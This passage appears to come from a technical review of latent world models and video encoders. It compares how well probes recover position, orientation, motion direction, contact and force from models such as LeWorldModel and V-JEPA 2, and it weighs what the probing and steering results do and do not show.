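The baselines score so differently in the two papers that results aren't comparable between them. LeWorldModel's linear correlation for cube position is 0.997 in Maes and colleagues' measurements but 0.765 in Zhang and colleagues', while its correlation for the block's angle on Push-T is higher in Zhang and colleagues' (0.998, compared with 0.902). PLDM's score for the cube's yaw is also higher there, at 0.742 compared with 0.061. Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 10 in the original paper, which may explain some of these differences. PLDM's settings may also have differed, since Maes and colleagues gave no weight to its term for recovering actions. Delta-JEPA's large gain on Cube therefore partly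 reflects a weak baseline, and its 0.983 for cube position is still below the 0.997 that Maes and colleagues found for LeWorldModel.

### Errors in pixels and millimetres

Suppose each of the four position coordinates in Push-T has a standard deviation of 100 pixels in the test data. The typical combined error would then be about 40 pixels for LeWorldModel's linear probes and about 10 for its MLP probes. The common test has a tolerance of 20 pixels, so the latent would contain enough detail to judge success, but linear probes could not recover it accurately enough.

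*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia et al., 2026) reports errors in millimetres for two simulated tasks from Robomimic, a robot manipulation benchmark. In Square, an arm has to fit a square nut over a peg. In Transport, two arms have to move a hammer from a lidded container to a bin. The latents come from the camera encoder of a robot control policy, and a separate predictor forecasts how they change. The system is therefore an action-conditioned latent model, but its encoder is neither LeWorldModel's nor a self-supervised video encoder.

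Linear probes located the object in Square with a root-mean-square error of 30 mm and the payload in Transport with an error of 84 mm. For the gripper in Square, the errors were 34 mm in position and 10.5 degrees in orientation. For the grippers in Transport, they were 87 mm and 5.8 degrees on one arm, and 57 mm and 4.0 degrees on the other.

These errors are large for the tasks. A nut on a peg has far less than 30 mm of play, and a gripper that closed 84 mm from a hammer's handle would miss it. Even the 4 cm tolerance in Cube would be hard to meet. If the reported figures are straight-line distances, with normal errors spread evenly over three axes, about 15% of the Square estimates and almost 90% of the Transport estimates would be off by more than 4 cm. A grasp also depends on the object's position relative to the gripper. If the object and gripper position errors in Square were independent,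 the error in relative position would be about 45 mm.

An and colleagues used only linear probes, so their latents may encode position more precisely in a nonlinear form, as LeWorldModel's do on Push-T. Probes on their comparison network, an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, had errors of 30 mm and 88 mm for the same two objects. Training on the task therefore made object position hardly any easier to read with a linear probe.

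The probe's own error also limits how well it can test predictions. When An and colleagues decoded the Square object's position, the error was 21.9 mm from predicted latents and 25.3 mm from latents of real frames. The probe therefore detected no added error in the predictions, but it could easily miss an error of 10 mm.

Measurements on a real robot are also in centimetres. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel and Delta-JEPA to take 3D points from a depth sensor instead of colour images, then trained both on 1,999 recorded robot episodes and probed them on 400 others. An MLP recovered the gripper's position to within 2.1 cm and its orientation to within 7.9 degrees from the Delta-JEPA version. The LeWorldModel version gave position to within 5.5 cm and contained very little information about orientation.

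### Why orientation is harder

An object's position is visible in a single frame, and it is already present in the way an encoder divides up the image. LeWorldModel's encoder cuts each frame into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. If patch $i$ has its centre at $p_i$ and the object covers a share $m_i$ of it, the object's centre is approximately

$$c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, p_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

An object seen from directly above keeps the same apparent size, so the total area it covers is constant and its centre is a weighted sum of its coverage of each patch. A linear probe can compute this sum if each token records how much of its patch the object covers. This helps explain why position probes were fairly accurate even on an untrained copy of Wan's network. LeWorldModel compresses the grid into a single vector, so it still has to learn to preserve the object's position, although that position is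 already available in the grid.

A similar sum cannot give the angle of a block that can be anywhere in the frame. Whether the block covers a particular patch is weak evidence of its angle unless its position is also known, and a linear probe cannot combine the two. The network has to compute the angle from several patches at once, and it may store the result in a nonlinear form that only an MLP probe can decode.

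Symmetry can make an object's yaw impossible to recover. A cube with identical faces looks the same after a quarter turn, so a probe cannot distinguish a yaw of 10 degrees from one of 100, however good the latent is. A T-shaped block avoids this problem because it looks different at every angle. A fairer target for the cube would be $(\cos 4\psi, \sin 4\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the yaw, because these values are the same for all four indistinguishable poses. LeWorldModel's linear-probe error for the cube's yaw was 0.996, almost exactly the error from always predicting the mean.

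Maes and colleagues suggest instead that compact latents have difficulty encoding fine rotation however they are trained. The PLDM result from Zhang and colleagues counts against both explanations. Their MLP probe predicted the cube's yaw with a correlation of 0.904 from a latent of similar size, so the frames must contain some information about yaw. That information might come from the cube itself or from the gripper, which turns with the cube while holding it.

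The end-effector's yaw is stronger evidence that LeWorldModel's latents are missing information. An MLP recovered yaw with a correlation of 0.917 from DINO-WM's latents but only 0.213 from LeWorldModel's, even though both models saw the same scenes. When Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to turn LeWorldModel's predicted latents back into images, the cube moved correctly but the gripper's angle was blurred or lost at longer horizons.

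Linear probes can recover the positions of even small objects. In Oberweger and colleagues' simulated scans, moving objects account for only 0.3% of the points in TwoRoom and 0.5% in Push-T, but the probes recovered positions with an R² of at least 0.94 in every environment. Small objects do make planning more vulnerable to sensor noise. Adding range noise equal to 0.25% of the scene's diagonal cut planning success on Push-T from 83.6% for one model and 70.8% for the other to below 5% for both. Performance barely changed on Cube, where about 15% of the points belong to moving objects.

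Position's main advantage is that a single frame shows it, which is not true under occlusion. LeWorldModel encodes each frame separately, so if a block is completely hidden, that frame's latent can reflect the block's position only through indirect clues. The predictor can use earlier latents, but on Push-T and Cube it takes only three at a time, spaced five steps apart. Occlusion may also have contributed to the 84 mm error in Transport, since the hammer starts inside a closed container. Probe scores are highest on TwoRoom and Push-T, but both show the scene from above with nothing blocking the view, so they provide no evidence about hidden objects.

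### Better probe scores, worse planning

Success on TwoRoom depends only on the agent's position. Linear probes predict that position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM latents, with a mean squared error of 0.008 for each, but PLDM reached 97% of its goals and LeWorldModel 87%. DINO-WM had by far the worst linear probe score, yet it reached 100%. Oberweger and colleagues found a similar gap between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. The released LeWorldModel succeeded in 85.6% of 500 episodes, compared with 99.8% for their own version of DINO-WM.

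*Fast LeWorldModel* reaches 98% on TwoRoom with the same encoder design and a different predictor. This gives some support to Maes and colleagues' view that the problem is in the dynamics or the planning. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the encoder and predictor are trained together and changing the predictor also changes what the encoder learns.

Reacher shows the same pattern as TwoRoom. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes recovered the arm's joint positions best from PLDM, with a correlation of 0.879, followed by LeWorldModel at 0.586 and Delta-JEPA at 0.537. Planning success was in the opposite order, at 64.3% for PLDM, 79.9% for LeWorldModel and 81.3% for Delta-JEPA.

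The two measures do sometimes agree. In Oberweger and colleagues' point-cloud models, a linear probe for the Push-T block's angle had an R² of 0.89 with the LeWorldModel version and 0.66 with the Delta-JEPA version, and the LeWorldModel version planned better by 13 percentage points. They regard the difference in how well the linear probe recovered the angle as a plausible reason. But an MLP probe recovered the angle well from both models (0.99 and 0.96), so if they are right, planning depended on how the latent encoded the angle.

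The same study also trained a network to produce a goal latent from the desired pose alone, the reverse of what a probe does. On Push-T, the LeWorldModel version reached 85.0% of goals using these constructed latents and 84.8% using latents of real goal scans, so position and angle seem to be all the planner needs from the goal on that task. On Cube, where the target specified only the cube's position and left the arm free, the Delta-JEPA version fell from 84.2% with real goal latents to 72.0% with constructed ones.

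A different planning method can also succeed with a less decodable state. *Representation World Model* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draw a straight line from the current latent to the goal latent and decode actions from successive points along it. On TwoRoom, an MLP recovered the state less accurately from this model than from LeWorldModel, but the model reached 99.67% of its goals. The model uses neither a predictor nor a search, so this comparison does not isolate the quality of the latents. In a cleaner comparison between versions of the same model on Push-T, an extra loss term raised the state probe's R² from 0.95 to 0.98, but success stayed between 95% and 97%. Removing the term that trains the model to recover actions along the line cut success to 39.4%.

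## Speed, direction and acceleration

A single frame shows where an object is, but without motion blur it does not show how the object is moving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turn this into a short proof. If a renderer $g$ draws each frame from the scene's configuration $q_t$ alone, and an encoder $E$ sees only that frame, then

$$z_t = E(g(q_t)) = h(q_t).$$

The latent is a function of the configuration, so it can carry no more information about velocity than the configuration does. A larger encoder or longer training does not change this limit.

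Tests on LeWorldModel are consistent with the proof. In all four standard small environments, linear probes recovered position with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, while every velocity probe scored slightly below 0. Giving the probe three consecutive latents did not help, although it could in principle estimate velocity by subtracting one position from another. A position probe with an R² of 0.95 has a typical error of 22% of the position's spread, which may well be more than an object moves between frames. Missing velocity information matters little on Push-T, because the released simulator damps free motion completely at every step, so the block stops when the pusher does. It would matter more with an object that slides, swings or falls.

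V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 take in several frames at once, so they can represent motion within a single set of latents. Joseph and colleagues give the most detailed account of how these models do this.

### The rolling-ball experiments

Joseph and colleagues simulated a ball rolling across a frictionless floor, filmed from directly above. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts 0.67 seconds. One dataset has 392 clips, covering 8 directions and 7 speeds (from 1 to 7 metres per second), with 7 starting positions for each pairing of direction and speed. In another 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and a constant force accelerates it at 2 to 10 metres per second squared.

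Joseph and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of the giant version of VideoMAEv2. Linear probes could decode speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could decode direction reliably only from about one third of the way through the network, which is layer 8 of 24 in V-JEPA 2 Large. At the same depth, the accuracy of probes that classify clips as physically possible or impossible rose from near chance to between 85% and 95%. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. The signals are strongest shortly after it and weaken towards the output, so probing only the final layer could underestimate what the encoder has computed.

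Speed probably appears early because V-JEPA 2 combines each pair of consecutive frames into one set of input tokens, so the first layer can detect how much changed between the two frames. The amount of change gives information about speed regardless of the ball's position or direction, and that information remains after averaging over the whole clip. To detect direction, the model must compare where the ball was with where it went.

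Early layers contain signals about direction, but these are tied to particular places in the image. Probes that read a single patch improved sharply between layers 7 and 8. From about that depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame also began to work on the other half. The transition is therefore mainly from local signals to ones that don't depend on position. In the version published at ICML in July 2026, Joseph and colleagues describe the variables as becoming "linearly accessible" there, a narrower claim than "accessible" in the February preprint.

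Probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and classifying everyday actions showed no such jump one third of the way through the encoder, so the jump is not a general effect of depth. A probe for detecting shuffled frames did show one. Direction also became easier to read at this depth in CLEVRER, a dataset of simulated scenes with several colliding objects, but R² there was at most about 0.35. The result for a single ball on an empty floor is therefore a poor guide to how accurately the encoder represents motion in a busier scene.

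Other studies disagree about the depth, although they mostly probe plausibility rather than an object's direction. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, reproduced the rise at intermediate depth in V-JEPA 2. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed four depths and got V-JEPA 2's best results from layers 75% or 100% of the way through, with every probe and benchmark they tried. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, accuracy was 69.8% at the first layer and 70.1% at the best one, a difference well within the variation between test folds. *What, Where, and How* puts the best depth for camera motion at 60% to 70%. An object's direction may become easy to read one third of the way through V-JEPA 2, but physical information probably does not all emerge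 there.

Video generators also encode speed. Esmati and colleagues took clips of a ball in flight and ran each generator's sampling process backwards, from finished video towards noise, to recover the intermediate latents. Linear probes then predicted the ball's launch velocity with an R² of 0.88 for the smallest Wan model and at least 0.99 for CogVideoX and LTX. In Wan, probes predicted plausibility best at block 22 of 30, but adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of the generated videos most. The layer with the best probe score may therefore not be the one that affects the output most.

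### A ring of directions

To find out how V-JEPA 2 stores direction, Joseph and colleagues modelled the activation $y$ of each unit in the network's MLP layers as a function of the ball's direction $\theta$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c \cos\theta + \beta_s \sin\theta + \epsilon .$$

The fitted curve peaks at one angle, the unit's preferred direction. At layer 8, most units followed such a curve closely, and their preferred directions covered the full circle, forming a ring. Units at layer 0 had no such organisation, and speed did not produce a ring at any reported depth. Neuroscientists have described a similar code for direction in the visual cortex of primates.

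Edits confined to the two-dimensional plane of the ring did not steer direction effectively. Joseph and colleagues counted the dimensions that encode direction with a form of iterative nullspace projection, removing one probe after another until new ones scored close to chance. Direction occupied about 40 to 50 probe dimensions in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output. The scores of successive probes rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern, which would make sense if the encoder stores direction in many pairs of sine-like and cosine-like features.

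These counts are approximate. For layer 8, the same paper's analysis of overlapping subspaces uses 136 dimensions, while its steering test ran out of usable probes after 25 two-dimensional ones, or 50 dimensions. The two analyses use different stopping rules and different amounts of data. The procedure may also count more dimensions than the code has. With fewer than 400 clips for latents with 1,024 dimensions, each probe can only approximate the directions that matter, and the next probe can pick up what it missed.

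The steering results were similar. Editing along one probe's directions left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target, about the same as with no edit. Editing along all the probes' directions reduced the error to less than 0.5 degrees. However, the method solves for the edit that makes all the steering probes output the target angle, so any test that uses those probes should show almost no error. The separately trained probe gives a fairer figure of 11.9 degrees.

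### What local attention contributes

The attention ablation described earlier was applied in the emergence zone. Joseph and colleagues also removed links based only on distance in the image or only on distance in time, where one time step covers two frames.

| Links removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible clip | Photograph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
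| Up to 3 patches apart | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 1 time step apart | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of the above | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 3 time steps apart | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Removing only one of the two kinds of short link hardly affects direction, but removing both nearly eliminates it. The encoder can apparently construct direction in more than one way.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility depend on a shared mechanism, local processing across space and time. The table only partly supports this. Cutting links spanning up to three time steps reduces plausibility almost to chance but leaves direction at 0.83, whereas the combined cut harms direction much more than plausibility. Both abilities need attention in these layers, but they seem to depend on different links.

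### The case against compact state variables

A physics engine keeps a short list of variables for each object and uses it for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 do not work this way. They point out that acceleration can be read out as early as velocity, that the encoders seem to represent speed and direction instead of horizontal and vertical velocity, and that direction takes up dozens of dimensions and is spread over many patches. They also find almost no overlap between the subspaces for direction and plausibility. Each of these observations is compatible with the encoders reusing variables more than Joseph and colleagues allow.

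**Acceleration.** A physics engine could derive acceleration from changes in velocity, so Joseph and colleagues expected acceleration to appear later if the encoder did the same. But every ball in the acceleration clips starts at rest. Its average velocity over a clip of length $T$ is

$$\bar v = \tfrac{1}{2} a T,$$

a fixed multiple of its acceleration. A probe could predict acceleration perfectly from latents that contain only average velocity. Clips in which balls start at different speeds would separate the two.

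Encoding horizontal and vertical velocity would also produce a ring. If a unit responds to a weighted sum of the two components, its activation for a ball moving at speed $r$ in direction $\theta$ is $r(w_x\cos\theta + w_y\sin\theta)$, which is a cosine curve with a preferred direction. Units with varied weights would have preferred directions that cover the circle. The fact that speed can be read out early is better evidence for Joseph and colleagues' view, since speed is not a linear function of the two components.

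The angles between the direction and plausibility subspaces average 69 to 75 degrees over most layers, and the overlap matches that of random subspaces. This null result doesn't rule out that the model reuses direction to compute plausibility. The possible and impossible clips come in matched pairs that differ at a single break point, so direction alone is almost useless for telling them apart. A model might compute plausibility by comparing predicted direction with observed direction, and a linear plausibility probe would still have no need to use direction itself.

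One angle copied into 50 dimensions is still one variable. The high number of dimensions shows that a researcher cannot easily edit the encoded direction of motion, and that no single pair of coordinates holds the only copy. It does not show whether later computations share the variable.

There is some evidence that speed has a compact, reusable code. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) connected a language model to a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trained it to answer questions about videos. They then deleted eight directions, which they had estimated by playing other clips at double speed. Accuracy on new combinations of speed changes fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, but only to 97.2% when they instead removed a random subspace with about the same energy. Answers about direction of motion hardly changed. Because the language model was trained to read speed, this result shows that the encoder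 makes such a code available but doesn't show whether V-JEPA uses it to predict.

The steering experiment has a similar limit. The second probe read the same layer that Joseph and colleagues had edited, so it could detect the edit even if the later layers and V-JEPA 2's predictor didn't respond to it. If the model then forecast a ball rolling towards the new angle, that would be evidence that it uses the variable in its computations.

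The clips also contain no contact, and Joseph and colleagues list contact dynamics and force among the things they did not study. A freely rolling ball needs very little state, because its position and velocity determine its whole path. But in Push-T the outcome depends on where the pusher touches the block, and the rolling-ball results don't show whether an encoder keeps a compact state for that task.

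### A different account of the same encoder

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, also an ICML 2026 paper, examines V-JEPA 2 Large using 400 synthetic clips of motion in 8 directions. A probe identified the direction of motion with 96% accuracy at layer 4, a sixth of the way through the network, and with 100% accuracy by layer 7. The subspace that encodes it spans about 580 of the latent's 1,024 dimensions (57%). Deleting this subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of random controls.

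The two studies agree that direction is easy to read by layer 7 or 8, that its code is widely distributed, and that a small edit is unlikely to control it. Their main factual disagreement is about the layer at which direction appears. Choosing among eight directions is a different task from predicting a sine and a cosine, and a probe that reads the whole clip can combine local signals into information that no single patch carries. Joseph and colleagues report moderate scores from averaged latents before the emergence zone. In their overlap analysis, the direction subspace grows from 14 dimensions at layer 2 to 114 at layer 3, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that direction is available only from layer 8. The sharp change at one third of the depth seems to hold for single patches and for generalisation across the image, but not for whether direction is decodable at all.

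The sizes, 580 dimensions and 50, are harder to reconcile. Some of the gap must come from the methods, since one study counts successive probes and the other combines sparse probes, principal components and differences between class averages. Neither number directly measures how many dimensions the model needs.

They also draw nearly opposite conclusions. *Causal State Variables* treats direction as a state variable with a causal function, while Joseph and colleagues reject compact state variables. The disagreement is partly verbal, because a variable can be causally important without being compact. *Causal State Variables* has evidence for reuse. Subspaces that aligned only moderately (0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) kept 99% of their causal effect. The effect carried over to real video, but was only 5.3 times that of the controls there. The ratios are strong evidence only if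 the controls match the subspace in size and variance, and the study did use four matched controls. However, it intervened on the frozen encoder, so it too does not show whether the model's forecasts depend on direction.

### Guessing direction from position

A probe can predict an object's direction of motion from its starting position alone. When someone pushes a cup from left to right, for example, the cup usually starts on the left. Kim and colleagues tested this with 1,200 clips of everyday actions and their mirror images. A probe on V-JEPA 2.1 distinguished leftward from rightward motion with 98.8% accuracy, but a probe on SigLIP, an image encoder that processes each frame separately, reached 97.4%. With either encoder, the position at the first time step was enough to solve the task. A high direction score on such clips is therefore almost no evidence that an encoder represents motion.

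The rolling-ball data rule out this shortcut, because Joseph and colleagues drew starting positions uniformly from the same square for every direction and speed. But a ball that rolls right tends to finish on the right, so its position at the end of the clip is still related to its direction. With the published speeds and starting area, and if the ball stays in view, a linear probe would predict direction with an R² of about 0.60 from the ball's position in the last frame alone, or about 0.34 from its average position. Both are well below the 0.97 at layer 8, so position alone does not explain that result, though it could partly explain moderate scores in earlier layers.

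The finding that speed appears early is more vulnerable to this problem. Fast balls end up further from the centre, so the squared distance from the centre in the last frame would explain about 46% of the variance in speed. Comparing the results with those from a single-frame encoder would show how much of the early speed signal requires motion.

The other datasets vary in how much position reveals about motion. In CLEVRER, objects can enter from outside the frame, and one that enters from the left must be moving right, so starting position probably helps predict direction. It is unclear whether position also predicts direction in the 400 clips in *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*. If it does, 96% accuracy at layer 4 would be unsurprising. On the control tasks in *Frozen in a Frame*, true position explained at most 8% of the variance in velocity, so position is a weak shortcut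 there.

Randomizing starting positions does not always prevent them from revealing the direction of motion. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) introduces 6,000 synthetic clips for each type of scene, with uniformly drawn starts, but it also requires the object to move a minimum distance without leaving the frame. If that distance were 30% of the frame's width, an object moving right would have to start in the left 70% of the frame, and one moving left in the right 70%. If starts were uniform within those regions, the starting position alone would distinguish left from right about 71% of the time.

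*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. V-JEPA 2 scored 66.0% and 60.0% on two measures, and VideoMAEv2 scored 56.8% and 47.7%, where chance is 50%. But part of V-JEPA 2's small advantage could come from recognising the final state, since an open fridge looks different from a closed one.

Playing a clip backwards is a stricter test because it changes only the order of the frames. On this test, Kim and colleagues report 80.8% for the large V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and 65.3% for SigLIP, whose probe could still use the order of the tokens. V-JEPA's lead is 15.5 points, compared with 1.4 on the mirrored clips.

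## Contact and force

Contact can be hard to see in an image. Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, point out that from a distance a robot hand around a cup can look the same whether it is not touching the cup, touching it lightly or gripping it firmly. They trained one world model on video and touch and another on video alone. In the video-only model's rollouts, objects often moved without anything touching them.

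Contact can also be very brief. In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) simulated collisions in which the objects touch for an average of 1.5 frames out of 30. A model that receives only every fifth frame would usually miss the contact and have to infer it from the change in motion afterwards.

Force is harder still, because the same motion can require different forces. A refrigerator door and a cabinet door swing through similar arcs, but a magnetic seal or a stiff hinge changes how hard someone has to pull. In a steady grip nothing moves at all. Suppose two fingers squeeze an object of mass $m$ from opposite sides, each with force $N$, and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$. Each finger can support a weight of at most $\mu N$, so the grip holds if

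$$2\mu N \ge mg, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

The minimum squeeze needed to lift a 200-gram object with a friction coefficient of 0.5 is about 2 N. The object would slip at 1.8 N and hold easily at 10 N, but if the fingers and object are rigid, the images before the lift could be the same in both cases.

### When vision does reveal contact

*NoContactNoWorries* (Patil, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how well vision alone can detect contact. Its networks were trained to predict which of a robot hand's four fingertips were touching an object, using images from a colour and depth camera on the wrist. They were scored by F1, which balances false alarms against misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. For a simulated hexagonal prism, the vision-only network scored 0.79 when the contact point was in view and 0.51 when it was hidden, as it was in about 61% of frames.

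Adding the hand's actual and commanded joint positions raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.85. When a finger meets an object, it lags behind its commanded position, and this lag is informative even when the camera's view is blocked. The full network also used a history of eight frames, and removing that history lowered the overall score on the prism from 0.89 to 0.78. A video encoder receives the history but not the joint positions. An action-conditioned predictor also receives commands, so it could in principle learn to use the lag if its latents also encode the fingers' actual positions.

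Soft grippers make contact easier to see because they deform. In *VISTA* (2026), features computed from a gripper's visible deformation distinguished three frames before contact from three frames during contact, and continued to change as the grip tightened. The demonstration is small, but it shows that the difficulty of seeing contact depends on the hardware as well as the model.

### Force in frozen video models

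*Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on what large models encode. The paper probes 13 models, some in more than one version, for a total of 16 entries in its main comparison. The models include image encoders, self-supervised video encoders, video generators and robot policies. None took force as an input or was trained to predict it. The paper does not test small action-conditioned models such as LeWorldModel.

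The videos come from two datasets with synchronised force measurements. In Hoi!, a person opens drawers, doors and cabinets with a handheld gripper that records the applied force. One camera is mounted on the person and another on the gripper. The probes were trained on videos from 12 locations and evaluated on about 130 contact episodes per view from six others. RH20T contains recordings of robots performing more than 140 tasks with a force sensor at the wrist. Its evaluation set has 6,600 contact episodes.

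Each video window lasts 8.5 seconds and is divided into 32 time steps. The probe has to predict the average size of the force in each step. It applies the same linear function to every token $z_{t,k}$ in a step and keeps the highest result:

$$\hat u_t = \max_k \left(w^\top z_{t,k} + b\right).$$

Contact usually occupies a small part of the image, so averaging over all tokens would weaken its signal. Taking the maximum lets the probe respond to one patch without information about where the contact is. A final step converts $\hat u_t$ to newtons.

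Tristram and colleagues scored three abilities separately:

- **When force is applied.** The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contact step gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen step without contact. Chance is 0.5. A step counts as contact if the force is at least 2 N.
- **How force changes.** The score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and measured force within each contact episode, averaged over episodes.
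- **How large the force is.** The score is R² over the time steps in contact episodes, which, unlike $r$, penalises errors of scale and offset.

The table shows results from the Hoi! gripper camera for some of the models. The last two columns give the same scores calculated using only steps with at least 2 N of force.

| Model | Kind | AUROC | r | R² | r, 2 N and above | R², 2 N and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
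| V-JEPA 2.1 | Video encoder | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Video encoder | 0.88 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| DINOv3 | Image encoder | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| DreamZero | Generator trained on robot data | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.33 | −0.31 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Generator | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.20 | −0.26 |
| OpenVLA | Robot policy | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.24 |

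Every probe detects contact well above chance, and DINOv3 does it as well as V-JEPA although it processes each frame separately. But most probes predict the magnitude of the force less accurately than a constant guess at the mean contact force. Only three of the 16 entries have a positive R² in this view, and none does from the person's camera. Even with an R² of 0.17, V-JEPA has a typical error only about 9% smaller than that of the constant guess. For the strongest tenth of forces, even the best probes are off by more than 6 N.

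The detection scores are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, the test is a poor measure of whether a model can tell a touch from a near miss, because the 2 N threshold classes a light touch as no contact and many of the other negative steps probably show a gripper that is nowhere near an object. Second, a baseline that knew only the task and the time within the recording reached an AUROC of 0.68 on RH20T without any video. The best model reached 0.76, so the baseline achieved about 70% of that model's margin over chance.

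The results on RH20T are otherwise similar. V-JEPA again has the highest correlation (0.20) and R² (0.13), and no other frozen model's R² reaches 0.1. V-JEPA's lead in R² comes partly from better calibration. When Tristram and colleagues rescaled each probe's output to best fit the evaluation data, V-JEPA's R² rose only to 0.14, while DreamZero and Wan reached 0.13 and VideoMAEv2 0.12.

The correlation is low on average, but it also depends strongly on how hard the contact is. V-JEPA and Wan both reach 0.48 in episodes where the force peaks above 20 N, but no model exceeds 0.04 in the 45% of episodes where it peaks below 5 N. Holding the 200-gram object in the earlier example takes about 2 N per finger, so a good score on forceful pushes would be poor evidence of how well a model encodes force during gentle manipulation.

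### Contact steps only

The last two columns of the table show whether the probes' outputs track force during contact. Each contact episode in the main evaluation also includes about half a second before and after contact, so a probe can get a positive correlation just because its output rises when the gripper touches something and falls when the gripper lets go.

When only steps at or above 2 N are included, correlation in the Hoi! gripper view roughly halves for most models. DINOv3's correlation drops the most, from 0.41 to 0.13, so most of its apparent ability to track force was contact detection. DreamZero now has the highest correlation. V-JEPA remains the only model with a positive R² on Hoi!, but at 0.05 it is barely better than the constant guess. Its correlations hardly change on RH20T (0.203 to 0.195) or from the person's camera (0.337 to 0.335), so some of its ability to follow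 changes in force does not come from detecting contact.

The decoded force also depends on the camera. During one 20.9 N push, the probe on V-JEPA gave 18.2 N from the person's view and 6.4 N from the gripper's. During another contact, of 17.0 N, the gripper's view was more accurate, giving 9.0 N compared with 4.5 N from the person's view. A reward based on the decoded force would change if the camera moved.

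### Could the probe be at fault?

A linear probe might be too weak to recover force, so Tristram and colleagues also trained an attention-based probe with about 4.3 million parameters on the final layers of the image and video encoders. From the person's view, it raised V-JEPA's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 and its R² from −0.14 to 0.07. R² stayed negative for every other encoder tested. Training the linear probe only on contact steps, or with a squared-error loss, lowered R² in every case they tried. V-JEPA's latents thus contain a little more force information than a linear probe recovers, but not enough to change the conclusion.

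General multimodal models did no better when given the frames directly. Tristram and colleagues showed several such models 16 frames from each of 131 Hoi! episodes and asked for the peak force. GPT-6 Astra ranked the episodes best, with a correlation of 0.46, but was off by 11.2 N on average. Claude Fable 5.1 had a smaller average error, 5.7 N, but a correlation of only 0.09. Always guessing the median peak from the training data gives an error of 6.7 N.

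### Robot data and force labels

One might expect training on robot recordings to help, since they are full of contact. There are four pairs of models to compare, each made up of a base model and a version with further robot training. The numbers below are correlations, and each arrow runs from the base model to the robot-trained one.

| Base model → robot-trained model | Hoi!, gripper view | Hoi!, person's view | RH20T |
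|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge → its DROID version | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Cosmos3-Nano → its DROID version | 0.42 → 0.38 | 0.11 → 0.08 | Not reported |
| Cosmos-Reason2 → GR00T N1.7 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.14 | Not reported |
| Wan 2.1 14B → DreamZero | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.15 |

Only DreamZero improves, and only on the Hoi! dataset. Tristram and colleagues suggest that predicting video and robot actions together may cause its features to carry some information about force. They also note that DreamZero processes video in order, chunk by chunk, while Wan attends to the whole window at once, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of robot training. A model may be able to imitate a recorded movement without representing the force behind it, which would help explain the general lack of improvement.

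Training directly on force labels works better. Tristram and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to V-JEPA 2.1 and tuned them to predict force on RH20T. With probes on the final layer, correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.33 and R² from 0.10 to 0.23. The frames must therefore contain force cues that are hard to read from the original latents.

Transfer to Hoi! was partial. When the probe trained on RH20T was applied unchanged to the gripper view, its predictions had a correlation of 0.21 using the tuned encoder and 0.03 using the original. R² was strongly negative in both cases, partly because the datasets use different sensors and robots. A new probe trained on Hoi! reached 0.52 on the tuned encoder's final layer and 0.43 on the original's, but the original encoder's best layer already reached 0.53. Tuning therefore seems to have made existing information available at the output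 rather than adding much to the encoder's best representation. Tuning made no difference for the view from the person's camera.

### Contact without pixels

Liu and Chen trained models on lists of object positions and velocities instead of video, so their results concern how a model handles contact when it doesn't have to infer this information from images. They used 900 simulated sequences, divided equally among free motion, collisions and occlusions, in which one object is temporarily hidden. Each model received eight frames and predicted the next eight. They trained a recurrent network, a transformer and a state-space model three times each.

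All nine models predicted positions better than a baseline that assumes constant velocity. A linear probe on their internal states identified the kind of event with perfect accuracy for every model. This accuracy alone is weak evidence that the models represent contact, because positions and velocities in the first eight frames may already show that two objects are on a collision course.

Liu and Chen's intervention is more informative. They deleted the direction in the internal state that distinguishes collisions from the other events, then measured how much the error in predicted position rose around the moment of contact. For occlusion, they deleted the corresponding direction and measured the error while the object was hidden. As controls, they deleted a random direction, deleted a random subspace, or used shuffled labels.

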